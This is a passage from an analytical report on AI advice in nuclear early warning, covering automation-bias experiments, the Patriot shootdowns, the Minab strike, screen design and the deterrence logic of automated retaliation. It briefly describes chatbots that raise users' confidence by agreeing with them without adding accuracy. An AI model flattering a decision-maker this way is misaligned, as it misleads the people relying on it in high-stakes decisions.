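The experiments mostly measure accuracy, which counts every mistake equally, so they don't justify removing the officer from a nuclear decision. If the software's ten mistakes were all false reports of an attack, the officer could do far more good by catching four of them than harm by rejecting nine correct assessments, provided the state could still retaliate later.

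### Advice from language models

Language models produce arguments rather than the prompts or labels that older aids produced, and several recent experiments have tested how these arguments affect readers.

Shaw and Nave (2026), at the Wharton business school, gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and the option of asking a chatbot. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. In the first of their three experiments, accuracy rose by about 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by about 15 when it was wrong, compared with people who had no chatbot. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) summarises the study as showing that users defer to AI even when they know it is wrong. The accuracy scores alone cannot show that, since a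 person who accepts a wrong answer may not have noticed the error.

A Princeton study described in Washington Technology found that an ordinary chatbot affected people much as one-sided evidence would, "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth". In a crisis, that could be worse than a wrong answer. A leader who already suspects an attack, and spends three of the seven available minutes questioning a model that tends to agree with them, may become more certain without learning anything.

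Professional training only partly protects people from bad automated advice. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. Those whose advice was free of errors scored about 85 per cent, while those who received deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored about 73 per cent. Doctors are more like warning officers than students are, because they have professional knowledge that should let them recognise bad advice, and most of the time it did. But the trial was small, and none of these experiments involved officers or intelligence analysts.

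### Signals that almost never come

Warning crews watch for something that rarely appears, and people are bad at this even without automation. During the Second World War, Norman Mackworth studied why British radar operators missed submarines late in their watches. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and were asked to report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half hour.

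People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they aren't tired. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among cluttered objects, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything learn to stop looking sooner and to lean towards answering "no".

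Experts also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 known breast cancers to the normal workload of a screening clinic, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30 per cent of them. When radiologists examined the same images in a test where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12 per cent.

Early warning looks even less favourable. The Space Force staff whom Sodders described dealt with about 1,200 false tracks for every real event. If Northrop's software worked as well as in its trial, it would reduce that to about 240. Real launches would still be rarer than the tools in Wolfe's hardest test, but they would make up about five times as large a share of the tracks as before. This is an argument for AI filters, but staff may stop checking tracks that the filter has marked as false.

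Officers who have never seen a real nuclear attack will tend to decide that an alarm is false. This tendency favours peace, and so far those decisions have always been right. Automation bias has the opposite effect, making officers more likely to believe what the screen shows. Which tendency is stronger probably depends on how much they expect an attack that day.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

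During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. They hit a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot.

The British inquiry into the first shootdown found that the Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The system that should have identified the aircraft as friendly was not working. The crew believed a missile was coming for them, had about a minute to decide, and fired. The army had trained them to react quickly and to trust the system. According to the inquiry, if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

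In the second case, the software showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes how a commander ordered the launchers made ready while the system was in automatic mode, and the system fired without a separate order to shoot. If that account is right, the crew had moved from being in the loop to being on the loop without realising it.

A Pentagon advisory board reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Patriots had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. As an illustration, if the Patriot software had mistaken one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would have reported about 41 false missiles and nine real ones, so a crew that trusted every report would usually have been wrong.

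The Patriot ran on fixed rules, so these were failures of automation but not of machine learning. It is well established that the software misclassified what it detected and that crews were trained to trust it. It is less clear how much automation bias was to blame. The Tornado's crew might have survived if the aircraft's identification system had worked, or if the Patriot battery had had better links to other units. With one minute to decide and no other data, the battery's crew had little basis for doubting what the screen showed.

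### A Chinese ship's cargo

In spring 2026, during the US–Iran war, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN first reported this on 18 September (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) details CNN's account. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst also used AI to write up the result in the usual format for intelligence reports, and the report went out to other parts of the military. Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the underlying intelligence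 and called off the operation.

CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the commands it contacted had commented when the story appeared. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Feng (2026) writes in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* that CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. One source said the report "almost started a war", but that is one person's opinion. Boarding a Chinese ship would have been a serious incident, but nobody knows how Beijing would have responded.

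Keating thinks the case looks like a textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, but only if the analyst had contrary evidence or an easy way to get it, and CNN's sources don't settle that. The term fits the report's readers less well, because they saw a familiar format and apparently took the report for ordinary intelligence work, so they were trusting a colleague. Warning them about automation bias would not have helped unless they knew a chatbot was involved. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating there had always been bad intelligence officers who did not question their sources. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from.

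The mistake also happened in the indirect way that worries Shanahan. An analyst outside NC3 wrote a report about nuclear components and a nuclear-armed rival, and other people acted on it. They had time to check it before anyone boarded, but on Blair's timeline a president would not have time to check.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, an airstrike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. It killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). In the war's first 24 hours, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps staff plan strikes. That is an average of one target every 86 seconds, although many people were working on the targets at once.

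Early reports blamed people for the deadly strike on a school in Iran. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) wrote that the compound had probably been on a target list that analysts had compiled over decades. The analysts, he wrote, had missed the school inside it or failed to record it. Human reviewers would have looked at the target again a day or two before the strike. Software could have compared old and new satellite images, but only if a reviewer had noticed something odd and asked for the comparison. Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because even a web search turned up the school.

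In September, American media reported Pentagon investigators' findings, which gave a different account of the strike on an Iranian primary school. The investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images and over-reliance on AI, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, which relayed the reports in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). Satellite pictures from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noted the change in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at US Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it.

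If this is accurate, it was an error of omission, and a purer one than in the flight simulator. The students' aid was supposed to flag problems and sometimes failed, whereas staff in the Minab case seem to have relied on a warning that, by Palantir's account, the company was never responsible for providing. Both accounts can be true, since people could have made the original mistake and then missed it because they trusted Maven. Albergotti observes that AI could have spotted the school, which helps explain why staff might have assumed it had checked.

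The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, and much remains unsettled. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. If so, the software did more than fail to object. Retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision. That is likely, but it is little evidence of control unless the person had the means and time to find out that the target was a school. According to Keating, Palantir has since changed Maven so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. Staff may now have better reason to trust it, and so may check even less themselves.

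### From the laboratory to nuclear command

Agahi treats Minab as a cautionary example for AI in nuclear early warning. The comparison is reasonable but needs care, because no published experiment appears to have tested how nuclear officers or national leaders respond to AI warnings of an attack. The nearest evidence comes from people in other jobs.

The pilots, doctors and radiologists made these errors despite their training, so nuclear crews' extensive training may not prevent them. Training may also teach the wrong lesson, as it did for the Patriot crews. The US rule requiring confirmation from two independent kinds of sensor is a better safeguard because it does not depend on people resisting persuasion.

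Teamwork may protect against these errors less than one would hope. In a follow-up to the student experiment, *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that two people working together made as many of them as one person working alone. But the members of each crew shared the same aid and gauges. In June 1980, the command posts were useful to one another because their screens showed different numbers. Ten officers who all read the same AI assessment are much more like the experimental crews than the officers of 1980.

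People rejected the machine's output in all three of the best-known false alarms, which is encouraging, but three cases are very few. If all such alarms were equally convincing, three rejections out of three would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with people accepting up to 63 per cent of them, because (1 − 0.63)³ is about 0.05. The officers of 1979 and 1980 also had direct sensor data that contradicted the alarm. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* points out that a leader at the end of a fully automated warning chain would have nothing to compare an alarm with.

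All three alarms came when officers had no particular reason to expect an attack. In a crisis they would expect one, and that expectation can lead people to disregard a machine even when it is right. In 1988, during fighting in the Persian Gulf, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's system had recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Software that reports no attack may therefore do little to calm people who are sure one is coming, and a report of an attack would confirm what they already believe.

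The extreme stakes could make people more careful than laboratory subjects, who don't expect to kill millions by trusting a chatbot. Research on algorithm aversion suggests that people grow warier of machines as a decision becomes more important. But waiting can also carry high stakes. The Patriot crew fired partly because they thought they would die if they waited, and a leader who expects to lose the country's missiles in ten minutes is under the same kind of pressure.

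Feedback is the largest difference. Pilots and doctors usually learn in time whether the advice was good. Warning crews also get some feedback, because they track test launches and conventional missiles every month and can find out whether a track was real. They can therefore learn how far to trust software to identify missiles, but nobody can learn in the same way how far to trust it to identify a nuclear attack. The president, who has to act on that assessment, lacks even the crews' monthly practice. A president's trust in an AI assessment will have to come from somewhere else, perhaps from years of getting good answers from a chatbot about other things.

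## Designs that help people judge automated advice

Intervening at the moment people make a decision may reduce automation bias more than warning them about it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites medical studies in which checklists and enforced pauses improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias did. Researchers have since tried changing when people see automated advice, what appears beside it and how they practise using it.

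Most of the tests had members of the public do everyday tasks, such as pricing used cars. No public experiment appears to have tested any of these designs on missile warning or nuclear decisions. *AI In The Line Of Fire*, an essay on nuclear command, recommends transparency, cross-checks and scenario training, but offers no data on whether they work.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the nearest military test. In it, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the same aircraft-identification task that Horowitz and Kahn had given the public, with 7 or 10 seconds to identify each aircraft. In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for civilians of similar age and education. They rejected correct advice about as often as the civilians did. The result is encouraging, but cadets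 could check each aircraft against a guide, and the civilians had taken the test three years earlier. Everyone also gave an answer before seeing the advice, so the experiment cannot show whether answering first helped.

### Answering before the machine does

People who have already recorded a judgement have something to compare the machine's answer with. Buçinca and colleagues tested this with 199 participants, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three times in four. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion. These three "cognitive forcing" designs interrupt people before they can simply accept a suggestion.

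When the AI was wrong, people who were shown its suggestion straight away followed it 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for those using a forcing design. Forcing designs raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8 to 27 per cent. But people with no AI got 49 per cent right on the same pictures, so the designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. The three forcing designs did about equally well, and none improved overall accuracy.

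Forcing designs can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which three such designs did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations when 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

A related design makes people give a reason before they confirm the system's advice, for example by ruling out an alternative. A warning officer might have to state why a track could not be a satellite launch. Buçinca and colleagues mention this method but did not test it.

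In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) studied the drawbacks of having people answer before they see the AI's advice. Participants prescribed medicine to imaginary aliens with a timer on the screen. They took 39 seconds per puzzle when the advice came with the question and 56 seconds when they had to answer first. In a second experiment, with 316 people, those under time pressure followed poor advice less often if they had answered first, but their overall accuracy was about the same.

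The extra 17 seconds reduced blind agreement but also led people to reject some good advice. This trade-off would be poor if all mistakes were equally bad, but it is much better for a state that can safely wait.

### Confidence figures and blank panels

In the meal experiment, adding a confidence figure, which is meant to show people when to be careful, worked no better than giving an explanation alone. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar result for questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. People who saw the AI's probabilities corrected 35 per cent of its wrong answers, up from 27.5, but accepted 55 per cent of its right ones, down from 62.5, so their accuracy hardly changed. The probabilities seem to have made people trust the AI less overall without helping them tell which answers to doubt.

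The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested as when they were told it was still being tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But they had randomised whether the advice was right, so the label didn't predict accuracy in their experiment. A similar label could mislead a warning officer if the testing covered only ordinary missile launches.

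Knowing why data is missing matters more to a warning officer than a precise percentage. In the earlier crisis example, a satellite alarm was 91 per cent likely to be real on its own, but only 1 per cent likely if an independent radar found nothing. A blank radar panel could mean that the radar found nothing, that any missiles would not be in view yet, or that the line is down. Only the first is evidence against an attack. The screen should therefore show which of these applies, and an officer could read this in a few seconds. This recommendation follows from the arithmetic, but experiments would still have to show whether officers use the information properly.

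Showing people the separate judgements behind an AI system's advice may not help them assess it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. An AI system gave advice based on photographs and technical details. Some participants also saw what it had concluded from the photographs alone and from the details alone. Seeing these separate verdicts made them worse at catching errors. They overrode wrong advice 35.8 per cent of the time, compared with 41.9 per cent without the verdicts. People treated agreement between the verdicts as proof that the advice was right, but disagreement did not change their decisions.

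This complicates the advice to keep satellite and radar assessments separate but does not refute it, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not its verdicts agreed. When sensors are independent, agreement makes a verdict more likely to be right. But officers might be just as impressed by agreement between two sensors that share software, and might ignore a radar that contradicts the satellites. Mishra and colleagues suggest telling people what a disagreement means for the system's reliability, which a warning screen could do in one line.

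### When explanations mislead

When an AI explains its advice, people often take the existence of the explanation as a sign of competence, though a careful reader might find a flaw in it and reject the advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

Explanations from language models also make people more likely to accept wrong answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with a model's help. They agreed with 78 per cent of its wrong answers when it gave no explanation and 83 per cent when it gave one. Links to sources, without an explanation, reduced agreement to 68 per cent, but people took about half a minute longer. Most participants never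 clicked a link. When the model was wrong, people who clicked were right 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who ignored the links.

In the LSAT experiment, by contrast, a language model's explanations raised the share of wrong answers that people corrected from 27.5 to 47.5 per cent, and people also accepted far more of the right answers. The results may differ because of how easily people could check the explanations. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. An LSAT question contains everything needed to test an argument about it, but a warning officer who reads that a track "resembles earlier launches" can't test that claim without seeing those launches.

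Persuasive explanations can still improve results when the AI is usually right. In the car experiment, they raised overall accuracy by about three percentage points, mainly because people accepted more good advice. But in the early-warning example above, only about 1 in 100 satellite alarms on an ordinary day would be real, so anything that simply made officers more willing to believe an alarm would mostly lead them to believe false ones.

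### A team that argues the opposite

A warning centre could assign a second officer, team or program to make the best case that an alarm is false. Research on second opinions gives some idea of the likely effect. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, lists second opinions among the measures that helped people rely on AI appropriately. But Mishra and colleagues cite a study in which a dissenting second opinion made people rely less on the first, whether or not the first was correct. In another study they cite, people trusted a panel of AI advisers too much when it was unanimous and hesitated when it was badly split.

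A permanent opponent would therefore probably make officers doubt real attacks as well as false alarms. A state that fears for its second-strike force might not accept that. The opponent would be more useful if it had to point to evidence, such as a radar that should have detected something by now but hasn't. It would also need data that the first system had not processed, or it might add only doubt. If the second team worked alongside the first, the only delay would be the time needed to hear its case, perhaps 30 seconds.

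### Planted errors

Airports have long tested security screeners on threats they almost never see. X-ray machines sometimes add a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, then tell the screener whether it was a test. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million such tests of 728 screeners at a European airport. Screeners who caught more of the false images also caught more of the real items that undercover testers tried to smuggle through. The tests are therefore a useful measure of skill, but this result does not prove that they improve it. Some images look artificial, and screeners may learn to recognise the ones they have seen before.

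Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose that organisations secretly put mistakes into AI advice to see whether staff notice. They have not tested the idea, and they would allow it for nuclear command only in a separate training environment. The false alarm of November 1979, when simulated attack data entered the live US warning system, shows why that separation is needed.

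Drills don't delay the response to a real alert, but they take a lot of staff time. Buser and colleagues found that it took roughly 100 planted images to measure a screener's performance with even modest reliability. An officer shown two planted errors a month would need more than four years to reach 100. Pooling many officers' results to compare two displays or procedures would be quicker.

The drills would also have to include scenarios in which the attack is real, some correctly reported by the software and some dismissed by it, so that officers could not get a perfect score by rejecting everything. The airport data is also one-sided because it shows how many threats screeners caught but not how often they wrongly suspected a harmless bag.

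### One alert on two screens

Suppose that satellites report three missiles during a crisis. On Blair's timeline, a warning team has about three minutes after detection to state its confidence. A poor screen and a better one could both use the same model. The poor one shows a red banner with the message that an attack is under way, a confidence of 94 per cent and a recommendation to report "high". Below the banner are a fluent paragraph of reasons and a large "Confirm" button.

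| Poor screen | Better screen | Finding behind the change | Extra seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the verdict immediately | Shows the sensor data first and hides the verdict until the officer has recorded "none", "medium" or "high" | People who answer first follow less bad advice | 17 |
| "Attack under way. Report high confidence." | "Three rising heat sources, consistent with missiles" | Descriptions sway people less than recommendations | 0 |
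| One combined figure of 94 per cent | Separate satellite and radar results, with the note "Radar could not see these missiles yet. No independent confirmation." | People ignore disagreement between sources unless, perhaps, someone explains it | 10 |
| A paragraph of reasons | Each claim next to the sensor readings behind it | Explanations can increase agreement with wrong answers, while sources reduce it | 30 |
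| A "Confirm" button | A second officer makes the case for a false alarm before the first confirms | A second opinion that disagrees reduces reliance on the first | 30 |

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in mental health crises. Recommendations from a biased AI system made both groups choose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the system flagged information without recommending anything, their decisions stayed unbiased.

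The changes add 87 seconds in total. This total is rough, because the 17 seconds and the first 30 come from experiments with puzzles and factual questions, and the other figures are guesses. A separate 30-second pause is unnecessary because the officer is already working while the verdict is hidden.

The full procedure would take 87 seconds, almost half of the warning team's three minutes. A Patriot crew with one minute to decide could not complete it. With that little time, the first three changes would be the ones to keep, since together they take only 27 seconds.

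### Speed against judgement

The remedies that best protect judgement take time and effort, and militaries often want AI in order to save both. With the better screen, about half the time that instant analysis could save would go to making sure somebody had thought about the result. A commander who bought the software for its speed would be tempted to remove the steps that slow it down.

Staff might also want to remove these designs. In the meal experiment, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that best reduced overreliance. If Northrop's filter left operators with 1,300 false tracks a month, spending 87 extra seconds on each would add about 31 hours of work a month, and people would probably start clicking through the steps without thinking. It makes more sense to save the full procedure for alerts that could lead to a conference call, and to rehearse it in a simulator often enough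 that it is familiar when such an alert comes.

Yet people need these protections most when they have the least time. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with AI. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct earlier estimate in about 7 per cent of cases. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger and moved the experts' estimates closer to the AI's. A government that adds AI to shorten its decision time may therefore make its officers less able to catch the AI's mistakes.

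Approving the software alone is therefore not enough. In the meal experiment, testing the AI's accuracy would have shown no difference between the designs, but people followed its wrong suggestions much more often with some designs than with others. Likewise, the same warning model might be acceptable if officers judge the sensor data first and have time to question the model's result, but unacceptable if they see only a red banner and have ten seconds to respond.

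Approval should therefore cover a particular model along with the screen, the procedure, the time allowed and the users' training. Officers should test the whole arrangement in a simulator, with planted errors of both kinds, before it enters service. If a commander later drops the step of recording a first judgement to save 17 seconds, the test results no longer apply, even if the model is unchanged.

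## How a rival's use of AI would be judged

A government that had tested its warning software, screens and procedures together could have good reason to trust them. The same system might frighten its rivals, who would not have seen the tests. Su and colleagues describe this as a security dilemma, in which a step that makes one state feel safer makes another feel less safe.

### What a rival can see

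Analysts can use satellite images to count missile silos and see submarines in port, but not to tell whether the software in a command post recommends a launch or orders one. Two bunkers could have the same antennas and the same number of officers, and differ only in whether the last step requires a person to act. A software update could add or remove that requirement overnight.

Planners therefore have to guess, and they have reason to guess pessimistically. Suppose, with invented numbers, that preparing for an automated system the rival doesn't have costs 1 unit, while failing to prepare for one it does have costs 9. Preparing makes sense once the chance that the system exists is above

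1 / (1 + 9) = 10 per cent.

Planners who were 85 per cent sure that the rival had no such system would still prepare for it, perhaps by building more missiles or arranging to launch faster. The rival would see any new missiles without knowing that the planners thought the system probably didn't exist. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with autonomous weapons: policymakers who don't understand the technology may overestimate it to avoid investing too little.

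In *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, Saltini (2023) warns that fear of falling behind could push the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises to adopt AI before anyone has verified that it is reliable. The paper draws on confidential dialogues among experts from these states.

### AI in early warning

A state that adds AI to its early-warning system would probably say that it wants fewer false alarms. If the software does reduce them, the rival benefits too, because missiles launched by mistake would hit the rival's territory. The rival's main fear is therefore an accident, and it has no way to check the software's error rate.

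A Soviet computer program called VRYAN, which estimated the risk of an American first strike, is a worrying precedent. According to a 1990 report by the US president's intelligence advisory board, cited in *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), the Soviets fed the program selective data that tended to confirm their beliefs about American aggressiveness. The resulting bias contributed to a war scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during the NATO exercise Able Archer. A state can't easily correct the errors of such a program when a rival relies on it, because the state doesn't know what data the rival used.

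A rival may also fear for its second-strike force, because software that tracks missiles for warning can also help to shoot them down. American interceptors could not stop a full Russian or Chinese attack, but they would have a better chance against the few missiles left after an American first strike. Russian or Chinese planners could reasonably worry about this even if the United States wanted the software only to improve warning.

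### A machine that retaliates

An automated retaliation system would give a rival more reason to fear an accident, because nobody would be there to reject a false alarm. If the system responded only to nuclear explosions on its owner's territory, a rival with no plans to attack would have little else to fear. But the owner could set the system to respond to much less than that, and use it to protect its own invasion of another country.

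*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) explains why this might work. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed state is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. The theory compares such a crisis to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so only the other driver can avoid the crash. In the theory, giving a computer the launch decision would have the same effect. The paper quotes the political scientist Dan Reiter's remark that "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

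The loss of control that makes the threat believable also makes it dangerous. If both drivers throw out their steering wheels, they crash. A driver who does it unseen gains nothing and still can't swerve. A real system could also fire when nobody had crossed the line. Suppose it had a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of mistaking a routine flight for an attack. Over a 60-day crisis, the chance of a mistaken launch would be

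1 − 0.999⁶⁰ = 6 per cent.

The leader could keep a way to cancel the launch, but that would weaken the threat because the rival could hope the leader would cancel.

### The Estonia experiments

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the theory on two samples of the British public and on 117 members of parliament (MPs). In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

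In one version of the threat, people stay in control of the launch. In the other, AI will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect the NATO action. In both versions, British and American intelligence have confirmed the order. Each member of the public read one version, while the MPs read both in random order. Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and said whether they would support Britain taking part in crossing it.

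The table shows how answers about the automated threat differed from answers about the human-controlled one.

| Measure | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Significantly higher | 0.6 points higher, not significant |
| Support for crossing Russia's line | Significantly lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
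| Estimated chance of a launch by mistake | Over 13 points higher | Significantly higher | 1.6 points higher, not significant |

In the first public sample, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 per cent when Putin would decide. The wording may have exaggerated the difference. One group was told that a computer would make the final decision and the other that Putin would, which could have reminded the second group that he might back down. The second experiment left out both sentences and people still found the automated threat more believable, so the wording can't explain the whole effect.

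The MPs' answers fit the theory less well. Automation is supposed to work by making the threat more believable, but the MPs put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both versions. They were still less willing to cross the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have thought that an automated threat would be easier to cite to voters as a reason for backing down. The experiment tested neither explanation, and in a sample this small the 9-point difference is only ten or eleven people.

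Making the threat explicitly nuclear affected the MPs more than automating it. They first read a vaguer warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons. Their opposition to crossing the line rose by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale when the threat became explicitly nuclear, and by another 0.18 when it became automated. A leader could therefore get about two-thirds of the combined effect from an explicit nuclear threat, without giving up any control.

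*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes the changes in attitude as "meaningful but modest". They may be smaller in a real crisis, because the scenario assured everyone that the system existed and was switched on, whereas a real leader would have to convince a sceptical rival. The results are better evidence that automation could tempt a leader than that it would bring victory.

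### AI that finds missiles and submarines

Software that searches satellite images for mobile missile launchers, or sonar data for submarines, is mostly outside NC3, so a promise of human control over nuclear decisions doesn't restrict it. The state using it may regard it as ordinary intelligence work, but a rival would mainly fear losing its second-strike force, and in a crisis might take a sudden increase in tracking as preparation for an attack.

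Chinese analysts fear for their mobile launchers, and a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, described by Su and colleagues, warns that AI and better sensors could expose American missile submarines. The report recommends that the United States acquire missiles that can move by road. Su and colleagues also mention an American, British and Australian project to use AI on sonar data to track Chinese submarines, and a Chinese satellite, thought to carry AI processors, that photographed the US Navy base at Norfolk, Virginia.

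It is easy to exaggerate what such software could do. An attacker has to follow a launcher until a weapon arrives, as Horowitz and colleagues point out, and finding it once is not enough. A launcher that drives off at 40 km an hour could be anywhere within 20 km after a 30-minute missile flight, an area of

π × 20² = about 1,260 square km.

If a warhead could destroy any launcher within 3 km, it would cover about 28 square km, so the attacker would need around 45 warheads to be sure of destroying one launcher. Roads and terrain would narrow the search. Sensors could narrow it much further if they tracked the launcher throughout the missile's flight and could redirect the missile. AI might help most with this.

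The attacker would also have to find nearly everything. Suppose that all six of China's missile submarines were at sea and that AI gave an attacker an independent 90 per cent chance of finding each one. The chance of finding all six would be

0.9⁶ = 53 per cent.

If an American attack had a 53 per cent chance of destroying all of China's submarines and a 47 per cent chance of leaving at least one to retaliate, an American president would be reckless to launch it, but a Chinese leader might still find the risk intolerable. The two could therefore agree on these odds and disagree about whether the software was a threat.

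### Who has most reason to automate

Horowitz and colleagues argue that the states least sure of their second-strike forces have the most reason to automate, because they fear being unable to retaliate. Schwartz and Horowitz add that a state might automate because it fears a rapid conventional defeat, or because it is already losing on the battlefield and needs to gamble. If this is right, a state that gets better at finding its rival's missiles gives that rival a reason to automate, and so increases its own risk of being hit by accident.

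As far as the public record shows, vulnerable states have mostly responded by changing their missile forces. According to Su and colleagues, Pakistan has worked on missiles that carry several warheads, partly in response to Indian missile defences that use AI. China has built many more silos. Neither country is known to have automated a launch decision, although outsiders might not know if either had.

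AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* attributes this restraint to authoritarian leaders' dislike of handing important decisions to anyone. Under China's "Chairman Responsibility System", only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a nuclear launch. Schwartz and Horowitz think a claim of automation might be more believable from an autocrat known to distrust the military. The two views are compatible, because an autocrat could insist on making the decision while alive but prefer to leave it to a machine rather than the generals after death.

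### How Washington, Beijing and Moscow see one another

Officials tend to describe their own country's AI as help for human decision-makers. In December 2024 Sergei Karakaev, who commands Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". He explained that specialists had not yet fully studied the AI the force was introducing for routine operations. An American planner may find this less reassuring than a Russian listener would, because "currently" leaves open the possibility of replacing the human later.

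American officials judge China largely by its hardware and its apparent plans. They cite its new silos as evidence that it may be moving to launch on warning. Yang Chengjun, a retired officer of China's missile force, added to that impression in 2020 when he said that China could respond "within a few minutes" and retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed. Su and colleagues note that nobody has directly linked AI to this possible move. An American planner could still easily assume a link, since AI would be an obvious way to speed up warning.

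Chinese writers worry about American reconnaissance, and some also worry about AI in nuclear control systems generally. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist in internet governance, warns that the opacity of such systems could make people doubt their decisions in an emergency. Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng write in a 2018 Tsinghua University report, cited by Su and colleagues, that Russia and China both fear for their mobile launchers. Russia has argued that it is too early to discuss rules for military AI because states lack a common understanding of it. Some analysts suspect that Russia simply wants to keep its options open.

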